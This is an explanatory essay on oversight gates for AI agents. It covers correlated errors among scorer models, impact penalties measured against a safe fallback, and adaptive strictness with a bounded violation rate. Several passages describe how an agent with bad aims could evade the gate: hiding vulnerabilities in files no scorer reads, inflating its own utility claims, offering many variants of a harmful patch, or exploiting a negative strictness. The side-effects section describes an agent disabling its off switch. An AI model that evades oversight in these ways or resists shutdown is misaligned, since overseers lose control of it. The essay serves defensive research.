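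Weighting did help Weaver, but its scorers varied much more in quality than Kohli's nine models. Those models were right 64% to 72% of the time on MNLI, so their accuracy-based weights were nearly equal.

Correlated errors also limit how much fixed weights can help. At least one model was right on 94.9% of the MNLI items, so the correct answer was nearly always available. But when most of the panel makes the same mistake, the system has to favor the minority, and weights that stay the same for every item don't indicate which items these are.

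Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from these panels goes further than the results support. On SNLI, giving all the weight to Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have raised accuracy from 77.7% to 84.2%, closing 46% of the gap. An overseer with enough labelled cases might have found that weighting, though it would mean replacing the panel with one scorer.

Afrin and Shihab also found no rule that clearly beat the plain mean when five reward models picked from 32 answers to school mathematics problems. This was a weak test because the model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, leaving few good answers to find.

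### Better models make more similar mistakes

Panels of more accurate models may have higher correlations. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models on two sets of hard multiple-choice questions. Accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so the comparison used a measure that removes this effect:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

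Expected agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if they erred independently. In the simplest version, two models agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time, the expected agreement is 82%, so an observed agreement of 91% would give a similarity of 0.5.

Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accurate models were more likely to share errors. In one case, models from Google and the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

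These studies are from early and mid-2025 and rely mostly on multiple-choice questions, so the trend may not hold for current models or for judging an agent's actions. The trend slightly favors overseers who use weak models, because those models were less alike, but weak models also make more errors.

A separate problem is that a scorer can favor an agent that resembles it. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether other models' written answers were right or wrong, and each gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. A scorer that shares the agent's misconception is likely to approve the resulting mistake.

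### When the agent chooses the cases

The effective number describes errors on a given set of cases. An agent can change which cases the scorers see, so errors that are rare in ordinary work may become common in the actions it proposes.

Each scorer's error can be divided into a part that all the scorers share and a part that is its own, and averaging reduces only the second. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the example of twelve evaluators whose random noise is independent but whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging cuts the noise to 0.29 of one evaluator's but leaves the bias almost unchanged, reducing it only as much as 1.1 independent evaluators would.

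Choosing the action with the highest score makes the shared error worse. Suppose φ is 0.4, the errors follow a normal distribution, and the panel is so large that only the shared part remains. For a single action picked at random, the average error is zero. If the system picks the highest-scoring of 10 equally good actions, the panel overrates that action by an average of 0.97 standard deviations of one scorer's error. With 100 actions, this rises to 1.59. Afrin and Shihab prove an upper bound on this effect that grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. The effect occurs even without bad intent, because picking the highest score favours actions that the panel overrates.

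A penalty for disagreement misses errors that the scorers share. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone cannot show whether an action deserves its high scores or every scorer has overrated it, so no other formula based only on the scores can reliably detect shared errors. Detecting them requires an outside measure of quality or further assumptions.

An agent with bad aims could look for such errors deliberately. Suppose none of the scorers reads configuration files. If one ordinary patch in a thousand has a dangerous change there, the panel can still have an excellent record. But an agent that knows about the gap and wants to introduce a vulnerability can put the vulnerability in a configuration file every time. All the scorers would then approve the patch, so even the minimum rule would let it through.

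The average correlation does not determine how often all the scorers fail together. Suppose three scorers are each wrong half of the time. In one panel, all three are wrong on a quarter of the cases, and on each remaining quarter a different scorer is wrong alone. In another, no scorer is wrong on a quarter of the cases, and on each remaining quarter a different pair is wrong. Every pair of scorers has a correlation of zero in both panels, but all three are wrong together on 25% of cases in the first panel and never in the second.

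*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that real models also fail together more often than their correlations suggest. On 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, all 67 models tested were wrong, while a standard statistical model based on every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% figure is a rough estimate because it rests on 17 problems, with a 95% interval from 3.0% to 8.1%.

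### Making scorers more independent

Using models from different developers is the easiest step, but its benefit varies. In Kohli's panel, the correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same developer and 0.39 for two from different developers. Yet the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.603. The overseer therefore has to measure the correlations on labelled cases instead of inferring them from who developed the models.

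Even a real fall in correlation may prevent few shared mistakes. If two scorers wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, then:

P(both accept it) = p₁p₂ + φ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

If two scorers each wrongly accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this rate to 8.2%, while halving the error rates and leaving the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 4.2%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 15 open models, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose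 from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Giving the scorers different information is likely to help more when they share a blind spot. One could read the changed code, another the agent's commands and a third the configuration files. Kohli and Scarinci and colleagues gave every scorer the same material, so their results do not show how much different information would reduce the correlation. It would at least close the gap in the configuration example, whereas adding more models that read the same files would not.

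Scorers can also use different kinds of check. A test suite has its own weaknesses, but because it runs the code, a convincing explanation of a patch does not affect its result. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate the value of such variety with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the safeguards add nothing.

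A less reliable check can therefore be the better addition. Suppose the existing scorer misses 10% of harmful actions. If a second model misses 8%, all of which the first also misses, the two together still miss 8%. If a crude test instead misses 30%, independently of the first scorer, the two together miss only 3%. The test may raise more false alarms, though, which would block more harmless actions if either check can block an action.

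Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to detect some shared errors without labels. The overseer asks two scorers about a claim and its opposite, exactly one of which is true. If both scorers accept both statements, they have both accepted the false one. After an adjustment for the scorers' tendency to answer yes, this check caught 30% to 78% of the false claims that both accepted in their answers, depending on the dataset. It misses cases where both scorers accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent.

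## Penalising departures from a safe fallback

A mark of 0.7 is hard to interpret by itself. The patch may be flawed, or the scorer may give 0.7 to every patch in an untidy codebase. Calibrated Collective Oversight therefore penalises an action for the difference between its marks and those the same scorers give to the fallback. The idea comes from research on side effects, the damage an agent does because nobody thought to forbid it.

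### Attainable Utility Preservation

Suppose the designers of a factory robot reward it for delivering parts quickly and forget to mention the expensive machine in its way. They can correct the goal after the robot knocks the machine over, but the machine stays broken. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed Attainable Utility Preservation, a method that doesn't need a list of things to avoid. The robot gets auxiliary goals besides its main one, and it incurs a penalty for any action that changes how well it could achieve them.

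Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward that the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in situation s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. (Later rewards count slightly less.) If ∅ stands for doing nothing, the penalty with n auxiliary goals is:

penalty(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, ∅)|

The agent divides this penalty by a scaling factor so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter. It then maximises its main reward minus λ times the scaled penalty.

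The auxiliary goals can be arbitrary, because a broken machine makes the robot worse at any goal that involves the machine. Turner and colleagues generated the goals at random in small grid worlds, and as few as five goals were enough to prevent side effects. Grid worlds are a very easy case, though, because the agent can learn the value of every action in every position.

The agent's incentives depend on what the penalty compares its actions with. If the penalty compares the world with its starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent any change, including changes that other people make. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where the agent took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. If the penalty instead compares the world with one in which the agent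 never acted, the agent has a reason to undo its own work. An agent rewarded for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt can collect its reward and then put the vase back to reduce the penalty, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. Turner and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step only.

This step-by-step comparison can miss delayed effects. Suppose the agent will be shut down in two steps unless it disables its off switch. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step, so disabling it now seems to make little difference. If staying switched on is the only auxiliary goal, the penalty is 1 with the discounting from the paper's experiments. It would be 250 if the comparison were with actually being shut down. Simulating several further steps of doing nothing after each option fixes this,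 but it requires a model of the environment.

The off switch is also the reason to penalise an agent for becoming better at its auxiliary goals. An agent that avoids a shutdown can achieve almost every goal better than one that is switched off, so a penalty on decreases alone would be zero for avoiding it. In Turner and colleagues' tests, an agent trained with the full method left the off switch alone, while one penalised only for decreases disabled it. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern with a related method, but noted that penalising increases makes it harder for an agent to bring about changes that people want.

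### Replacing the value functions with scorers

Nobody can calculate Qᵢ for a coding agent in a real repository. Overman and Bayati keep the form of the penalty and replace each Qᵢ with the mark from a scorer, qᵢ. With k scorers and a fallback a₀, the penalty is:

Δ(s, a) = |q₁(s, a) − q₁(s, a₀)| + … + |qₖ(s, a) − qₖ(s, a₀)|

The system carries out the candidate with the highest value of U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), and takes the fallback if there is a tie.

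In the example with three patches, every scorer gave the minimal patch 0.8. The thorough patch has marks of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, so its penalty is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.7. The medium patch has marks of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, so its penalty is 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2.

| Patch | Utility | Penalty | Value at λ = 0.5 | Value at λ = 1 | Value at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.30 | −0.40 |
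| Medium | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Minimal (fallback) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The thorough and medium patches are equally good when 1 − 0.7λ = 0.6 − 0.2λ, so λ = 0.8. The medium patch and the fallback, the minimal patch, are equally good when 0.6 − 0.2λ = 0.25, so λ = 1.75. The system therefore submits the thorough patch when the strictness λ is below 0.8, the medium patch when it is at least 0.8 but below 1.75, and the minimal patch when it is 1.75 or higher.

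Subtracting the fallback's marks cancels any error that shifts all of a scorer's marks equally, so a harsh scorer that takes 0.3 off every mark contributes the same penalty as a lenient one. An inflated mark can't get an action approved either. A mark of 1.35 from scorer 3 was enough to get the thorough patch past the mean rule, but here it would raise the patch's penalty from 0.7 to 1.25.

Overman and Bayati leave out the scaling factor because their system adjusts λ as it runs. This corrects the overall size of the penalty but not the balance between scorers. If one scorer used a scale from 0 to 100 and the others used 0 to 1, the first would determine nearly all of the penalty, so designers need to put the scores on a common scale first.

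The useful range of λ can also be narrow. If the medium patch had a penalty of 0.3 instead of 0.2, the system would submit it only for λ between 1.0 and 1.17. With a penalty of 0.33, the system would never submit it and would switch directly from the thorough patch to the minimal one. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) warns that designers who lower λ in fixed steps may go straight from an agent that does nothing to an unsafe one.

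### How much strictness is enough

The fallback has no penalty, so its value stays at U(s, a₀) however high λ is. It is at least as good as another candidate a when:

U(s, a₀) ≥ U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a)

If Δ(s, a) is positive, we can rearrange this to:

λ ≥ [U(s, a) − U(s, a₀)] / Δ(s, a)

Each candidate has such a ratio, and any nonnegative λ at least as large as all of these ratios forces the fallback. In the example the ratios are 0.75 / 0.7 = 1.07 and 0.35 / 0.2 = 1.75, so λ = 1.75 is enough. If there are finitely many situations and candidates, and every candidate except the fallback always has a positive penalty, some finite λ forces the fallback in every situation. The fallback does no harm by assumption, so the loss at that λ is zero. Overman and Bayati's guarantee on the violation rate depends on this result.

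Preventing harm usually takes less strictness than forcing the fallback. Let κ be the smallest penalty of any harmful action and B the largest utility advantage that any candidate has over the fallback. The value of a harmful action can then exceed the fallback's by at most B − λκ. This is zero or less when:

λ ≥ B / κ

If only the thorough patch is harmful, B is 0.75, κ is 0.7 and the threshold is 1.07. The system can still submit the medium patch at that strictness. The threshold is higher than necessary, since the thorough patch already scores below the medium one at 0.8. Nobody can calculate κ in advance without knowing every harmful action, so the formula is more useful for understanding the method than for choosing the strictness. It shows that an overseer needs more strictness when the agent has more to gain from harmful actions, and less when the scorers distinguish those actions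 clearly from the fallback.

Errors in the marks raise the threshold. Suppose that κ* is what κ would be with ideal marks, and that σ is the sum of the largest errors each scorer can make. Every term of the penalty compares two marks, and both can be wrong, so the penalty can be off by up to 2σ. The threshold becomes:

λ ≥ B / (κ* − 2σ)

With κ* at 0.7 and three scorers that are each off by at most 0.05, the threshold rises from 1.07 to 1.88. With errors of up to 0.1 it is 7.5, and with errors of up to 0.12 the formula gives no threshold. This bound holds even if the scorers all make the same mistakes, which is useful because language models' errors are strongly correlated. But it has to cover the case where every scorer is as wrong as possible at the same time, so adding equally good scorers does not make the condition easier to meet.

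For losses between 0 and 1, Overman and Bayati use a weaker condition, that the penalty is at least c times the loss for some constant c. Any λ of at least B / (cε) then rules out actions with a loss of ε or more. If B is 0.75 and c is 1, a λ of 1.5 rules out losses of 0.5 or more, but ruling out losses of 0.1 or more requires a λ of 7.5.

### Harm that the marks don't show

These results depend on harmful actions getting a penalty. Suppose all three scorers miss a vulnerability in the thorough patch and give it 0.8, the same as the minimal patch. The thorough patch then has a penalty of zero and a value of 1.0 at every strictness level, so the system always submits it.

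A tiny difference in marks helps in theory but hardly in practice. If one scorer marked the patch 0.01 below the fallback, a strictness of 75 would block it, but the system would stop submitting the harmless medium patch at a strictness of only 1.75. Designers could guarantee a positive penalty by adding a small constant to the penalty of every action except the fallback, but this would have the same problem. Random variation in the scorers' marks makes an exact tie unlikely, but it doesn't help tell harmful actions from harmless ones.

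Raising λ can make the system less safe over some range, because it moves the choice towards actions with smaller penalties, which are not always less harmful. If the medium patch contains the vulnerability and the thorough one is fine, raising λ from 0.7 to 1 replaces a good patch with a bad one. The system becomes safe again only when λ reaches 1.75.

Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant where no λ gives a good result. The penalty depends on the mass of waste, so the system prefers a reaction that produces a little toxic waste to one that produces a lot of harmless waste. A low λ risks toxic waste, and a high λ shuts the plant. Scorers that judge toxicity would help, which is an advantage of allowing any scorer. However, because Δ uses an absolute value, it still ignores whether they judge a change to be better or worse.

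A patch that all three scorers marked 1.0 would have a penalty of 0.6, the same as a patch that they all marked 0.6. If the first patch had a utility of 1.0, the system would reject it at any strictness of 1.25 or higher, even though every scorer preferred it to the fallback. The original reason for counting increases doesn't apply well here. A rise in Qᵢ can mean that the agent has escaped a shutdown, but a high mark from a code reviewer usually means that the code is good.

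An alternative is to count only marks below the fallback's. The medium patch's penalty would fall to 0.1, and the system could submit it up to a strictness of 3.5. Inflated marks still wouldn't cancel low marks from other scorers, since they would add nothing to the sum. But if every scorer rated a harmful patch above the fallback, its penalty would be zero and no strictness could block it, whereas the two-sided penalty could. Counting only lower marks is probably better for a scorer with a good record of recognising safe actions, and counting both directions is probably better for quantities such as the number of permissions an agent holds, where a large change either way deserves attention. Neither version stops an agent that can predict the marks and makes its harmful patch score exactly like the fallback.

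### What the agent's side controls

The agent's side supplies the utilities as well as the candidates. If the agent reports its own utilities and nothing limits them, it can claim a utility of 100 for a harmful patch. B then rises to 99.75, which raises the threshold for the thorough patch from 1.07 to 142.5. In Overman and Bayati's software test, the experimenters' formula kept utilities between 0 and 1, so the agent couldn't do this. A real system needs a similar limit. Even with one, an agent can assign the maximum utility to its harmful option and barely more than the fallback's utility to every harmless one.

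The agent's control over the candidates is harder to limit. It can't remove the fallback, but it can make every other candidate harmful, so that the user has to choose between a harmful candidate and a fallback that does very little work. It can also offer ten versions of one harmful patch. If they all have the same utility, the rule picks the one with the smallest penalty, which is the version whose scores differ least from the fallback's. Drawing the candidates from several agents, or limiting how many one agent may offer, would reduce this problem.

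### Choosing a harmless fallback

Doing nothing is a poor fallback for a task that needs continuous control. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a car on a motorway, where doing nothing probably causes a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a crash also distorts the comparison with the fallback, because the agent gets no added penalty for spilling coffee in a car that would crash if it did nothing.

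The two-sided penalty makes such a fallback especially dangerous. Suppose three scorers each give steering 0.9 and letting go of the wheel 0.1. Steering then has a penalty of 2.4 because the scorers correctly rate it much higher, and a high enough λ makes the system let go.

For software, the natural fallback is to change nothing, which can leave a serious bug in place, or to ask a person, which is only as safe as the person's answer. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Overman and Bayati's fallback was the agent's own minimal patch, which the experimenters never told it to sabotage. An agent with bad aims of its own could put a vulnerability in that patch too. The fallback would then be harmful, and a second patch with the same vulnerability might get similar scores and a small penalty. A fallback that comes from outside the agent is safer.

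Another option is to pick a new fallback each time, for example the candidate with the highest average mark or the one whose lowest mark is highest. Overman and Bayati tried both, and the violation rate stayed near its target. But these rules make the fallback depend on the scorers, so a mistake they all share can lead the system to treat a harmful action as the safe fallback. The choice of fallback also changes the outcome in the three-patch example, where the medium and minimal patches tie for the highest average. If the medium patch were the fallback, the system would submit it at any strictness of 0.57 or above and would never submit the minimal one.

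Sometimes every option does some harm. In a test with text-based games, Overman and Bayati made the fallback the action with the fewest ethical violations and counted only violations above that minimum as a loss. The fallback therefore has zero loss by definition, but the guarantee covers only avoidable harm, not total harm. It also requires something that can count violations before the system acts, and if that count is reliable, it could be used to choose the action directly.

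### A warning needs a better alternative

Even a harmless fallback may be the wrong response to a warning. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, studied systems that step in when an agent seems likely to fail. Their main tests used small language models as agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. They replayed each run to the same point several times and tried letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert, and quitting.

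When the estimated risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was the best response in 46% of cases and quitting was best in 48%. The two kinds of case were mixed at every level of risk, so no threshold could separate them. Calibrating the risk estimates didn't help, because rescaling a score leaves the cases in the same order. One recalibration cut the calibration error of an agent's confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006 without changing the quality of the decisions.

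Zhang, Wan and colleagues trained the monitor to predict the utility of handing over instead of the chance of failure, keeping the same inputs and the same kind of model. Regret, the average gap between the utility of the best response and that of the chosen one, fell from 0.513 to 0.094.

The advantage also survived a live test on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over when the system handed a task on:

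| System | Tasks handed over | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Hands over when failure seems likely | 48% | 37% |
| Trained on the results of each response | 35% | 45% |
| Always hands over | 100% | 40% |

The better system probably gained partly from giving up at the right times, since the penalty for failure was as large as the reward for success and the penalty for quitting was almost zero. The test doesn't separate this gain from the effect of better handovers. The approach also did little on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only help available was having the same model check its answer. Regret fell by 0.029 on one set, and the improvement on the other was too small to distinguish from zero.

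A system with a single fallback can't distinguish handing over from quitting. Calibrated Collective Oversight allows any number of candidates, so designers could include a handover to a stronger trusted model. They would need to estimate the handover's utility from what happens after handovers, rather than from how risky the agent's own plan looks.

Interrupting an agent can also spoil work that was going well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small model to predict failures and then either undid the agent's last action or sent it a warning. Suppose a fraction p of tasks would fail without intervention, intervention rescues a fraction r of those, and it ruins a fraction d of the tasks that would have succeeded. The change in the success rate is:

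p × r − (1 − p) × d

Intervention therefore helps only if p is greater than d / (r + d). In a pilot on ALFWorld, r was about 12% and d about 56%, which gives a threshold of 82%. The agent failed 89% of the tasks, which is above the threshold, and in the full test intervening raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several steps, the same approach cut one agent's success rate from 64% to 38.5% or lower, although the failure predictor ranked a failing case above a successful one about 94% of the time. These interventions sent the agent back to try again or distracted it, so the figures don't apply directly to a gate that picks another finished patch. They are more relevant when the system replaces one action partway through a long task and the agent has to continue from there.

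A scorer can also be accurate because it uses information that doesn't help choose between actions. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) tested failure predictors on coding agents. Predictors that read the agent's work rated a failing run as more likely to fail than a successful one about 62% of the time. A score that ignored the run, and used only the share of other models that had failed the same issue, did so 92% of the time. That score would contribute nothing to Δ, because it would be the same for the fallback and every other patch for an issue. Designers choosing scorers for this kind of gate should test how well each one ranks different patches for the same issue.

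## Adjusting strictness after each outcome

Because nobody can calculate the right strictness in advance, Calibrated Collective Oversight starts with a guess for λ and changes it after every action. Overman and Bayati took the update rule from *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023).

The idea comes from forecasting. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) wanted forecast ranges that contain the true value at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time, even when the data keep changing. Their method widens the ranges after a run of misses and narrows them after a run of hits. Lekeufack and colleagues applied the same kind of correction directly to decisions. In one of their simulations, a robot picked items off a conveyor belt, and the rule set the belt's speed with a target of 5% failed grasps. Over 1,000 runs of 2,000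 steps each, the average failure rate stayed within the target. The robot also did as well as one whose belt ran at the best speed for that target, a speed nobody would know in a real factory.

### The update rule

After each action, the system sees the loss ℓ and updates the strictness:

λ ← λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here η is the step size, a positive number that the designers choose. Overman and Bayati used 0.3 in their software test. If the target rate α is 5%, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285, and a harmless action lowers it by 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015, so 19 harmless actions cancel one violation.

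Suppose that every issue the agent works on produces the same utilities and marks as the three-patch example, and that the agent hides a vulnerability in every thorough patch. The system submits the thorough patch when λ is below 0.8, and the medium patch from there up to 1.75. Starting from zero, it behaves as follows:

| Actions | Strictness λ | Patch submitted | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0, 0.285, 0.57 | Thorough | Yes |
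| 4 to 7 | 0.855 falling to 0.81 | Medium | No |
| 8 | 0.795 | Thorough | Yes |
| 9 to 27 | 1.08 falling to 0.81 | Medium | No |
| 28 | 0.795 | Thorough | Yes |

From action 8 onwards, the system submits one harmful patch in every 20, or 5%. After 300 actions it has submitted 18, or 6%, because it submitted three at the start.

A constant strictness of 0.8 would have blocked every one of these patches and still let the medium ones through. The rule never settles there because it lowers λ after each harmless action until another violation occurs. In practice, the violation rate reaches α whenever the agent proposes enough harmful actions, though users may expect it to stay well below α. If the agent proposes no harmful actions, the violation rate is zero and the system needs no strictness.

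### Why the violation rate is bounded

The proof has two steps. Number the actions from 0 to t, so that there are t + 1 of them, and let λ₀ be the starting strictness. Adding up all the updates gives:

λₜ₊₁ = λ₀ + η[(ℓ₀ − α) + (ℓ₁ − α) + … + (ℓₜ − α)]

The strictness is thus a running total of how far the losses have exceeded the target. Dividing by η(t + 1) and rearranging gives an exact formula for the violation rate:

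violation rate = α + (λₜ₊₁ − λ₀) / (η(t + 1))

The rate can stay well above α only if λ keeps growing in proportion to the number of actions. The second step is to show that λ can't keep growing that fast.

Let λ̄ be the strictness that forces the fallback in every situation, which is 1.75 in the example. Whenever λ is at or above λ̄, the system takes the fallback, the loss is zero and the update cannot raise λ. An increase can therefore start only from below λ̄, and a single update adds at most η. So λ never exceeds λ̄ + η, as long as it does not start above that level. Putting this maximum into the formula gives the bound:

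violation rate ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / (t + 1)

With λ̄ = 1.75, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.3, the numerator of the last term is 6.83, so the system can commit at most 6.83 more violations than the target allows, however long it runs. The violation rate can therefore exceed the target by at most 2.3 percentage points after 300 actions and 0.7 after 1,000.

An agent can come very close to this limit. If it hides a vulnerability in the medium patch as well as the thorough one, only the fallback is safe. The system then submits seven harmful patches in a row while λ rises from 0 to 1.71, takes the fallback for 17 actions, and afterwards submits one harmful patch every 20 actions. That makes 21 harmful patches in the first 300 actions, just under the bound of 21.8. Overman and Bayati use a similar example, with one harmful action and one fallback, to prove that no analysis could shrink the extra term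 by more than a constant factor.

The guarantee holds even if the agent is dishonest, its errors aren't random and future tasks differ from past ones. The agent may even know λ and time its errors accordingly. This generality is unusual for a statistical guarantee and is the method's main attraction. The proof does assume that the fallback is harmless, that λ̄ is finite and that the system observes each loss correctly and immediately, which is often unrealistic.

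Lekeufack and colleagues prove a slightly more general version, because caution can take time to work. For example, a fast-moving robot may need several steps to get out of someone's way. This version only requires the average loss to be low enough over any K consecutive steps at a safe setting, and the 1 in the bound becomes K. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani, 2025) shows that the same argument covers a wide family of methods. If a method corrects itself with a constant step size and its setting stays within limits, the average correction must approach zero.

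### Limits on λ

The unmodified rule can push λ below zero. In the formula U − λΔ, a negative λ turns the penalty into a bonus for departing from the fallback. Suppose λ falls from zero to −0.3 after 20 harmless actions, and the agent then adds a fourth patch with a utility of 0.5, which all three scorers mark 0. Its penalty Δ is 2.4, so its value is 0.5 + 0.72 = 1.22. The thorough patch has a value of 1.21, so the system submits the fourth patch, even though every scorer gave it the lowest score.

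A negative λ also lets the agent build up credit. After 300 harmless actions, λ would be −4.5. If the agent then made everything except the fallback harmful, it could get 22 harmful actions through before the system stopped it, compared with only seven if λ had been at zero.

In their software test, Overman and Bayati prevented both problems by resetting λ to zero whenever the update would make it negative. They state their theorem for the rule without this floor, but the proof still works. The floor can only make λ higher than the plain update would, so the sum of the updates becomes an inequality:

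λₜ₊₁ ≥ λ₀ + η[(ℓ₀ − α) + … + (ℓₜ − α)]

This still caps the total loss, and λ still can't exceed λ̄ + η. The floor removes only the guarantee that the rate will rise back to the target, and an overseer has no reason to want that guarantee. *Online Localized Conformal Prediction* (2026) derives an exact version for forecasts, with correction terms for the amounts cut off at each end.

Capping λ at the strict end is dangerous because it discards failures that would raise λ past the cap. If the designers capped λ at 1.5 in the example where both larger patches are harmful, λ would never reach the 1.75 that forces the fallback, and every patch the system submitted would be harmful. In *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback*, Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues (2026) identify the same problem in methods that search for cheap options while keeping a target success rate. Their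 method doesn't cap the running total. When the total passes a limit, the method chooses an option that is certain to succeed, which brings the total back down.

For an agent, this would mean taking the fallback whenever λ reaches some limit, such as 5, whatever the scores are. The limit would replace λ̄ in the proof. The bound would hold even if the scorers gave a harmful patch the same scores as the fallback, a case that no level of strictness can handle in the original formula. With η at 0.3 and a limit of 5, the agent could exceed its allowance by at most 17.7 violations. This safeguard seems easy to add, and designers would no longer have to trust that every harmful action has a penalty.

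### The starting point and the step size

Designers can reduce the early violations by starting with a higher λ₀. If they knew λ̄ and started there, the extra term would be only 1 / (t + 1). But a higher λ₀ also restricts an honest agent. Starting from 1.75, the system would submit one minimal patch and 63 medium ones before its first thorough one, even if nothing ever went wrong. That restriction is probably worth accepting in a new deployment, where nobody yet knows how the agent behaves.

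A larger step size also shortens the early phase. With η = 3, one violation raises λ by 2.85, enough to force the fallback immediately, so the agent that made both larger patches harmful would get one harmful patch through at the start instead of seven. But the system would react just as strongly to a single accidental bug, submitting eight minimal patches and six medium ones before the next thorough one. With η = 0.3, one bug raises λ from 0 to 0.285 and doesn't change which patch the system submits.

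*Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes the same trade-off in forecasting, where small steps adapt slowly and large ones can make the results oscillate. Thermostats and other controllers have a similar problem, because a rule that reacts only to accumulated error tends to respond late and then overshoot. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) adds two terms to a similar rule used in training. One responds to the current error and the other to how fast harm is rising, so the system can react before harm exceeds the limit. The proof above doesn't automatically cover a rule with these additions.

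A constant step size keeps λ moving even in stable conditions. Suppose each action has an independent 5% chance of causing harm at some fixed strictness. Over 10,000 actions at that strictness, the number of violations would have a standard deviation of about 22. The update rule guarantees at most 6.83 violations above the expected 500, so it has to tighten after bad luck and relax after good luck, even though the underlying risk never changed.

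Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove for forecasts that any method that holds the long-run rate to its target more tightly than about 1/√T over T rounds must keep departing from the ideal setting. They also found that these departures can be kept as small as possible by calibrating on past data in the ordinary way and intervening only when the limit is about to be broken. Tight limits on both sides of the target cause the departures. By their analysis, a tight upper limit with a loose lower one adds nothing to the rate at which errors grow, which is encouraging for oversight, where too few violations are not a problem.

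### Fixed and adjusted strictness compared

Adjustment should help most when the danger changes over time. Overman and Bayati tested this in a simulated 10-by-12 grid, where an agent had to reach a goal without harming any of eight species. The animals multiplied in summer and thinned out in winter over a 50-step cycle. The agent could move one cell in any of four directions or stay where it was, which was the fallback. The loss was 1 if the agent ended up in a cell with any animals.

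Both versions used the penalty from Attainable Utility Preservation, with one auxiliary goal for each species. One kept λ at 0.2 throughout, and the other adjusted it with a target rate of 22.5%. Each ran for five episodes of 1,000 steps:

| | Fixed strictness | Adjusted strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 22.5% | 22.9% |
| Variation in that rate between runs (standard deviation) | 1.3% | 0.1% |
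| Total reward | 62 | 70 |

The adjusted version earned 13% more reward than the fixed version at almost the same violation rate. Its violation rate also varied much less between runs, as the theory predicts, because after 1,000 steps the bound prevents the rate from going far above the target. The fixed version had no such bound, and its designers would have needed trial runs to find that a λ of 0.2 gives a violation rate of about 22.5%.

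Overman and Bayati also compared single paths of 70 steps, with both versions starting from the same arrangement of animals:

| Season and version | Animals harmed | Longest wait (steps) | Cells visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer, fixed | 88 | 24 | 34 |
| Summer, adjusted | 61 | 14 | 24 |
| Winter, fixed | 19 | 33 | 19 |
| Winter, adjusted | 55 | 12 | 36 |

In summer the adjusted version did less harm than the fixed one, and its longest wait was shorter. In winter it explored nearly twice as many cells but harmed almost three times as many animals. Overman and Bayati call this the correct trade-off because each cell has fewer animals in winter. But over the two paths together, the adjusted version harmed 116 animals and the fixed one 107. The rule counts a step that harms one animal the same as a step that harms ten, so it doesn't account for the total number harmed.

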